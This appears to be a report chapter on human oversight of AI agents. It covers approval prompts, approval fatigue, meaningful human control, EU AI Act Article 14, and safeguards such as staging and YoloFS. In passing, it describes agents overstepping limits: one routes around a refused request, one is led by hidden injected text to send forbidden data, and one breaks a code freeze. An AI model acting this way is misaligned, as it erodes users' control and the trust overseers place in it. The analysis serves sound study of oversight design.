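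Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed mainly human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but the plant's managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filter that started the accident. Elish finds a similar mismatch in aviation. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, while certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. The operator in Tempe also faced possible criminal charges, although Uber had designed the system she was supervising.

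Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press reported a computer mistake. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it. A few selected cases can't establish how common these zones are, but they do show that naming an overseer doesn't guarantee that blame is assigned fairly.

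If Anna approves an order for "usual tablets" and the tablets are the wrong strength, the company can produce a log of her approval. She could have refused the order, but she had no way of knowing that she should, so the fourth premise is false in her case.

### Meaningful human control

A better account of control could repair the responsibility argument, and *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers one. Campaigners and governments had demanded "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without a detailed theory of what it meant. The paper adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is truly their own. For machines, this gives two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing.

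Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The system would have to behave differently if those reasons or facts were different, so good results alone aren't enough. The paper's example is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies well only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

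Ruth's assistant could fail in the same way. If it reorders her warfarin every 28 days, its orders may be right for years. But if it still orders the drug after her doctor stops it, the orders were based on the calendar, not the prescription. The company could test for this by changing one fact at a time, such as the prescribed strength or whether Ruth is in hospital, and checking whether the order changes.

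Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold him or her responsible for those effects. Suppose the engineers know that the assistant can't read letters from doctors, but assume that families will deal with those. Anna knows that people will blame her if something goes wrong, but believes that the assistant reads the letters. Nobody meets both requirements, so nobody has meaningful control, even though Anna approves every order.

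Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that people have a duty to check, before relying on a system, whether it will let them do what they ought to do. Designers have a duty to make that check possible. This seems to divide responsibility more fairly than an approval prompt does. Anna should find out once whether the assistant reads letters, and the company should make the answer easy to find.

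On this account, someone can control a system without approving each of its actions. An assistant that reliably follows Ruth's prescriptions could satisfy both conditions without any approval prompts, if the company that made it understands its limits and accepts responsibility for them. The account is hard to apply, however, because it requires "sufficient" responsiveness to the relevant reasons and leaves the threshold to be set for each use. It also doesn't specify whose reasons count, as long as they belong to humans. If Anna configures the assistant to keep sherry out of the house and it does so reliably, the system may be under meaningful human control and still override what Ruth wants.

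### People should direct their own affairs

The fourth argument would apply even if the assistant never made a mistake. It starts from the claim that people are entitled to direct their own affairs, even when someone else would choose better. An assistant that decides for Ruth takes some of that control from her. She keeps it if she can see what the assistant is doing, refuse its decisions and change her mind.

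The sherry example shows how this argument differs from the argument from error. Drinking less might well be better for Ruth's health, so an assistant that stopped ordering sherry could be making no medical mistake. But the choice between a small pleasure and a small risk belongs to Ruth, so the assistant shouldn't make it for her, even with Anna's approval.

The main difficulty for this argument is that people already delegate such choices to other people. Ruth may let an adviser manage her savings or ask a neighbour to pick her groceries, and nobody thinks she has lost control of her life. Choosing to delegate is one way of directing her affairs, so this objection defeats any version of the argument that requires her to approve every purchase.

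On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain it, someone who knowingly settles a matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the outcome and can't blame the coin. In the same way, Ruth's choices remain her own if she knowingly leaves them to an assistant, but not if someone manipulates how she chooses. If the assistant favours brands that pay its maker a commission, and Ruth doesn't know this, she hasn't really chosen to delegate to an assistant that works this way.

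Delegating to a person usually comes with protections. Ruth can ask her adviser why he sold a fund, and she can dismiss him. An assistant's explanation may not match how it made its choice, and dismissing it may be difficult if, after five years, she no longer knows which pharmacy has her prescriptions. The argument therefore supports a right to understand roughly how the assistant chooses and a practical way to take the work back, with no limit on how much she delegates if she has both.

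Ruth's satisfaction would be weak evidence that she has them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on real conversations with Anthropic's Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality, yet the users rated those conversations favourably. Ruth might also be very pleased with an assistant that had gradually taken over decisions she would have wanted to make.

The argument also changes if Ruth develops dementia and can no longer follow what the assistant does. Someone else then has to make decisions as she would have wanted, which is a different job from catching wrong doses and may need a different person.

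### Whether to ban, justify or remove

People who accept some of these arguments can still disagree about what to require. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They distinguish five levels of autonomy, and the table adds examples from Ruth's assistant.

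| Level | What the model determines | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Turns a recipe into a shopping list |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths to follow | Sends a message to the shopping or the appointments function |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | Selects the booking tool and fills in a date |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | Books a blood test, then a taxi, then moves a delivery |
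| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to create and execute | Writes and runs a program to order from a new pharmacy |

The case for the ban comes from a review of research, products and news reports, organised around 14 values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. The review concludes that risks to people grow as they hand over more control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit. It is a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure harm at each level of autonomy. It also finds that some benefits, including efficiency and help with people's needs, may grow with autonomy, so "no clear benefit" seems too strong.

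Writing code is also an imperfect place to draw the line. Many coding agents already write and run programs, often within limits their users set. A multi-step agent that can't write code could still order Ruth a fatal dose if it had access to the pharmacy. The better reason to worry about new code is that it lets an agent do things that nobody tested or gave it a tool for. That supports strict limits on what an agent's code can reach, and a ban where nobody can enforce those limits.

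The opposite position is that people should not be involved wherever the machine is measurably safer without them. Suppose a pill dispenser gives a wrong dose once in 10,000, and Anna has to confirm each dose. She catches 80% of the wrong doses but mistakenly changes one correct dose in 1,000. Over 10,000 doses, she prevents 0.8 errors on average and adds about ten. If *p* is the machine's error rate, *d* the share of errors she catches and *r* the share of correct doses she changes, she reduces errors only if *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*r*. This condition becomes harder to meet as the machine improves.

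Matthias also describes cases where close supervision is impossible, because the machine has better information than its operator or handles too many variables too quickly for a person to follow. Waymo's cars, which have crashed less often than human drivers on the streets they have served, are probably the best current example of a machine that does well without a driver. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the view that strong AI could offset human error, but reply only that people should always keep some control. That doesn't address the calculation above, where Anna's control causes most of the errors.

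A system that performs well on average may still make a new kind of error, so someone has to keep measuring its performance after the human leaves. The manufacturer can monitor thousands of dispensers and recall a faulty batch even if Anna is no longer involved in each dose. The safety case also answers only the argument from error. The dispenser may count tablets better than Anna, but its accuracy doesn't settle whether Ruth should keep taking a drug that makes her dizzy.

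Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people generally can't provide the oversight that such policies require. In his view, the policies then legitimise flawed systems by making them look safe, and let agencies and suppliers avoid accountability. Before institutions adopt an algorithm, he wants them to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review that justification.

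This criticism fits Robodebt well, because clerks could check the arithmetic but the fault lay in the method. A duty to justify the method publicly might have exposed the 2014 legal advice before the letters went out.

Green's proposal has drawbacks. Some evidence about oversight appears only when people use a system, so a strict rule could block useful tools unless it allowed small trials. The proposal also suits institutions better than individuals. A health service that wanted to give assistants to thousands of patients should have to justify them first, but Ruth shouldn't need public approval to buy one for herself.

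Of the three positions, Green's gives institutions the most useful starting point, because it requires them to demonstrate the doubtful premise of the argument from error. The health service can remove Anna's checks if the evidence shows that they add errors, but it shouldn't use the assistant if the evidence shows that the assistant is unsafe without checks and that nobody can check it properly.

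### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design the systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe state. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before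 anyone acts on it.

These abilities correspond closely to the argument from error. The article also requires more than a human in the loop, since a prompt that hid the strength of Ruth's tablets would hardly let Anna interpret the output. But an overseer who can catch errors may still miss them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically meet such demands at each decision. Awareness of automation bias is an especially weak requirement, because a person can know about the bias and still have no time to check.

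The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This duty would cover a care company that ran the assistant for its clients, but not Anna when she helps her mother, because private, non-professional use is exempt.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of products already subject to EU safety rules, such as certain medical devices.

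Most of what Ruth's assistant does would probably fall outside Article 14, because ordering groceries and booking appointments are not on the list of sensitive uses. The medication function might fall under it if regulators treated the software as a medical device that needs independent assessment, and the oversight requirements would then apply from August 2028. Regulators are more likely to treat it that way if it recommends doses than if it only repeats an order.

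## When human checks work, and what to build beside them

People can check an agent before, during or after its work. A law or product manual that only requires "human oversight" doesn't specify when or how often they should check.

### Four kinds of check

The most common safeguard is the approval prompt, where the agent pauses, shows its next action and waits for a yes or no. This can stop an error before it does damage, but the person sees only one step at a time. Reviewing a plan takes less time and can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the request, although the agent may later depart from the plan. Someone who watches the agent and can interrupt it sees what it actually does, but has to notice an error and react in time. Inspecting the finished work takes the least attention and shows the whole effect, but it helps only if the person can still undo the work.

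Suppose an agent has to merge two customer lists. If its plan starts with deleting the older list, a reviewer would see that the agent misunderstood the task. If the plan is right but the agent picks the wrong file, a reviewer could catch the mistake in an approval prompt that names the file. Duplicate customers are easiest to spot in the finished list.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions and oversight, 69% interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, 52% check the result at the end, and 31% review changes step by step. Half set limits in advance, and 40% let the agent run with little monitoring. Many combine several of these approaches, since the percentages add up to far more than 100%.

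### When a check is worth its cost

A check on an agent, like a check on any automated system, is worthwhile if the harm it prevents on average exceeds its cost. Suppose an agent is about to change a live database, and a human reviewer's attention costs $2 per check. The agent makes a mistake one time in 1,000, the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, and each mistake would cost $200,000. The check then saves $100 on average (0.001 × 0.5 × $200,000), far more than it costs. If a mistake would cost only $20, the same check would save one cent on average, which is less than the $2 it costs.

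Users are usually less likely to catch an error when an agent prompts them more often. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day. A mistake could cost $200,000 in any of ten of them and $20 in any of the other 190. The user has the patience to check 20 prompts a day properly and clicks through the rest. If the agent asks only about the ten dangerous actions, the user checks them all properly, has a 50% chance of catching any given error in them, and saves $1,000 a day. If the agent asks about all 200 actions and the careful checks fall at random, that chance drops to 5%, and the prompts save about $100 a day.

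This result depends on which actions the software picks, but it doesn't have to pick very well. If it asked about only two of the ten dangerous actions, those two prompts would still save $200 a day, twice as much as 200 prompts. But the other eight dangerous actions would get no check, so they would need some other protection. Real users also don't spread their attention at random. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which makes long series of prompts somewhat safer than the calculation suggests.

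Perhaps few actions need a prompt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions were irreversible. At that rate, fewer than two of the 200 would be. Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions, and the researchers could not inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons. Some reversible actions also deserve a prompt, because undoing them can take days.

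### Checking to save time

In *When Should Users Check?* (2025, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026), Zhou, Roy and colleagues calculate when an agent should pause so that a task takes the user as little time as possible. They first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks each. When a result was wrong, people usually went through the steps from the beginning until they found the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

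The model assigns a time to each of these activities and a probability of success to each of the agent's steps. For any stretch of steps between two checks, it adds the time needed to confirm the result to the expected time lost to errors. An algorithm then works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks with the lowest total expected time.

Longer stretches between checks require fewer confirmations, but each error leaves more work to redo. Suppose every step succeeds 95% of the time and an error spoils all the steps after it. If the user finds an error when checking after 20 steps, the agent has to redo about 12 of them on average, compared with about six if the user checks after ten.

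In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They finished 13.5% faster on average with checks along the way than with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred having checks along the way. This is good evidence against leaving every check to the end, but it doesn't show how the schedule compares with a prompt before every action, the arrangement that tires people most.

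The model also leaves out much of what the checking rule covers. It counts only the time lost to an error, so it would treat a payment to the wrong person the same as a badly cropped photograph if both took equally long to redo. It assumes that a check always reveals whether the work is correct, but participants missed an error in five of the 40 trials in the preliminary study. The schedule therefore suits long, repetitive tasks with repairable mistakes. It doesn't suit irreversible steps, which need a check before the agent takes them, because the model's checks come afterward.

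### How people answer approval prompts

Approval fatigue means that people stop paying attention to prompts after approving many of them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower than reported.

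The same paper cites a report that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. Like any overall acceptance rate, this doesn't show how many bad requests got through. The more useful number is the share of approved requests that users would have refused after a careful look. Researchers could estimate it by showing users a random sample of the requests they approved, with the effects of each one spelled out.

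Software that learns from past approvals can make the problem worse. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. If a tool treats 50 hurried clicks from a tired user as standing permission, that permission still applies on days when the user is alert.

Rules written in advance to avoid prompts can also fail. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The rules users wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or having an AI model review each one. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they were still prompted for decisions, and they explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running.

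Even a refusal can be ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued in another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limits. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file may not mind if it finishes the task without the password, but may object to any other attempt to get it.

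### What a prompt should show

A person can read an approval prompt carefully and still lack the information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Some steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Here an attacker's hidden text causes the request, but an agent that had lost the user's restriction could make the same one.

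The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's rules. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
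| The same information, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and call it exploratory.

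Mistaken refusals matter more than they appear to in the table, because most everyday requests are legitimate. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe and people otherwise behave as they did in the experiment, the prompt that states the consequence would lead them to catch about 0.3 more unsafe requests per 1,000 than the short description would, but also to mistakenly refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. Even ignoring the extra reading time, the detailed prompt is better only if approving an unsafe request costs more than about 190 times as much as a mistaken refusal. That is very likely for a $200,000 database error. For a $20 error, a mistaken refusal would have to cost less than about ten cents. Detailed prompts therefore make most sense for the few actions that justify any prompt.

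### Checks that miss the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check finished work. They gave 36 people who knew Python six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic tests in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, so it passed the tests but was wrong. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

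Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a known outcome. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A user's feeling of having checked enough is therefore a poor estimate of their chance of catching an error.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory tests, but many of their extra checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, recognised it in 30, and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

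Knowing what could go wrong seems to matter a lot. Beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results suggest that organisations should choose overseers who know the task, even if they have rarely used the agent.

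A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

The 39% shouldn't be used as a general value in the checking rule. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, far more than the one error in 1,000 in the example, and such frequent defects could have kept people alert. But nothing real was at stake, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because of it.

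### What experienced users do

Anthropic's measurements of Claude Code show how oversight changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

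Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, emphasising that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Both descriptions fit, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

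Neither figure measures how well users catch errors. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise when users stop approving each action, even if they watched no more closely than before. Many interruptions are also unrelated to preventing harm. Users provided missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Better evidence would be the share of harmful actions that new and experienced users stop in time on similar tasks.

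An agent can also start a check itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps when a request is ambiguous, but an agent that has confidently misunderstood something won't ask. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

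### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseers lose practice, as Bainbridge argued, and a long series of routine approvals encourages quick rather than careful judgements, so people would become worse at oversight the longer they do it.

They propose six groups of remedies for developers and for the organisations that use agents.

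| Group | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Friction at important moments | The user records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Design of decisions | The agent completes a unit of work, and the user reviews all the changes together |
| Monitoring of oversight | The organisation plants known errors and counts how many the overseer catches |
| Training and exercises | Overseers regularly do the task without AI |
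| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Design of roles | The person who approves an action doesn't benefit from approving it |

The position paper reports no tests of these remedies. Many draw on research into other kinds of automation, and a few are new, such as tracking whether overseers stop asking for information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues call for studies of how well the remedies work with agents. They also acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, and that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance that produces data employers could reuse to judge performance.

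They argue that better tools, such as clearer explanations and logs, are necessary but can't make up for exhausting sessions or an overseer who doesn't know the task. The results for beginners in *Looks Fine to Me* support this.

Other results from that experiment fit the main claim less well. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions performed. They did not check more often, but their checks seem to have been better targeted. The experiment covered only one session, and some participants had begun to suspect a trap. Still, it suggests that oversight does not have to decline and can improve when people find out what they missed.

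Overseers at work seldom get this feedback, because a missed error may not surface for months. Planted errors could provide it. Someone who reviews 200 actions a week, with one error in 1,000, meets a real error about once every five weeks. Adding two planted errors a week would give that person about ten planted errors for every real one. The software would have to block the planted actions if the overseer approved them. To test the idea, an organisation could give a random half of its overseers planted errors and feedback, and after six months compare how many new errors each half catches.

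### Safeguards that work without attention

The remedies so far are meant to raise the chance of catching an error, but reducing the loss is often easier. Suppose a tested backup cuts the cost of the database error from $200,000 to $2,000. The check that saved $100 on average now saves $1, less than the $2 of attention it takes, so the prompt is no longer necessary.

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can damage. An agent that schedules meetings needs to read a calendar and add events, but it rarely needs to delete the calendar. Permissions should also expire. If an agent works for one hour a day and has access only during that hour, the access is exposed to mistakes and stray programs for one hour a day instead of 24. If Crane's token for managing web domains had expired when that work was finished, it would no longer have worked when the PocketOS agent found it.

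Backups belong in a separate account that the agent can't access. Somebody also has to practise restoring them, since an untested backup may turn out to be incomplete. Staging keeps an agent's changes apart from the live version until a person approves them or they pass an automatic test.

A delay before an irreversible action gives people time to notice a mistake. They still have to pay some attention, but a missing database is much easier to notice than one dangerous command in a list of 200. The length of the delay matters, because two hours on a Friday night may protect nobody, while 48 hours would run until Sunday night.

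Spending limits work in a similar way. A $50 daily limit caps the loss from a malfunctioning shopping agent at $50 if its owner checks the account every evening. If the owner checks only once a month, the agent could spend $1,500, so a daily limit should come with a monthly one.

All these limits must be enforced by software that the model can't change, because a limit set only in the instructions is as weak as Lemkin's code freeze. The limits must also fit the work. Zhong and colleagues found that restrictions on coding agents often blocked legitimate tasks, and that repeated requests to lift them led users to switch the restrictions off entirely. Even a permission that fits the work leaves some risk, because an agent that has to pay suppliers can pay the wrong one.

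### YoloFS

YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for coding agents, combines several of these safeguards. The agent's changes go into a staging area, and the user's original files stay unchanged until the user accepts the changes. Snapshots let the agent see what each command did and return to an earlier state if something went wrong. YoloFS also controls access to sensitive files, with rules that the user can adjust while the agent works instead of writing them all beforehand.

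YoloFS differs from an ordinary approval prompt mainly in that it tracks the effects of a command. A routine-looking request to build a program may run other scripts that change files elsewhere on the computer. Neither the user nor the agent can see this in the text of the command.

With YoloFS, agents undid the hidden damage in eight of 11 test tasks. In the other three, the agents took the changes to be part of the job, but the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed less interaction with the user with it.

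Eight successes in only 11 tasks are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The researchers designed both the system and the tests, so independent tests on other tasks would be valuable. The result for routine tasks is also encouraging because people tend to switch off safeguards that slow down their work.

The three remaining tasks show why agents can't do all the checking themselves. An agent that has misunderstood its task may mistake the damage for progress, so a person has to review the staged changes at the end. If the user accepts them unread, staging only delays the harm. But the review requires one decision instead of dozens, and the user can make it after seeing what the agent did. Researchers could measure how much protection the review adds by planting harmful changes among harmless ones and counting how many of the harmful ones users reject.

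### What undo cannot reach

Restoring a file can't undo a leak of its contents. If an agent leaks a password, the owner can replace it, but can't take back what a stranger has already read or copied. Leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues analysed. The best protection is to keep secrets out of the agent's reach, which is one reason YoloFS controls access to files as well as changes to them.

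YoloFS covers only files on the user's computer. It can't recall an email, reverse a payment or restore a record in another company's database. A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. For example, an email program could hold an agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them, and a shop could wait an hour before packing an agent's order.

Harm to third parties is harder to undo, even when the record is easy to correct. Suppose a landlord's AI agent cancels a heating repair by mistake. The landlord can rebook it, but the tenant, who never saw an approval prompt, has already spent a week in a cold flat. As in Tempe, the person who decides how carefully to check doesn't bear most of the harm.
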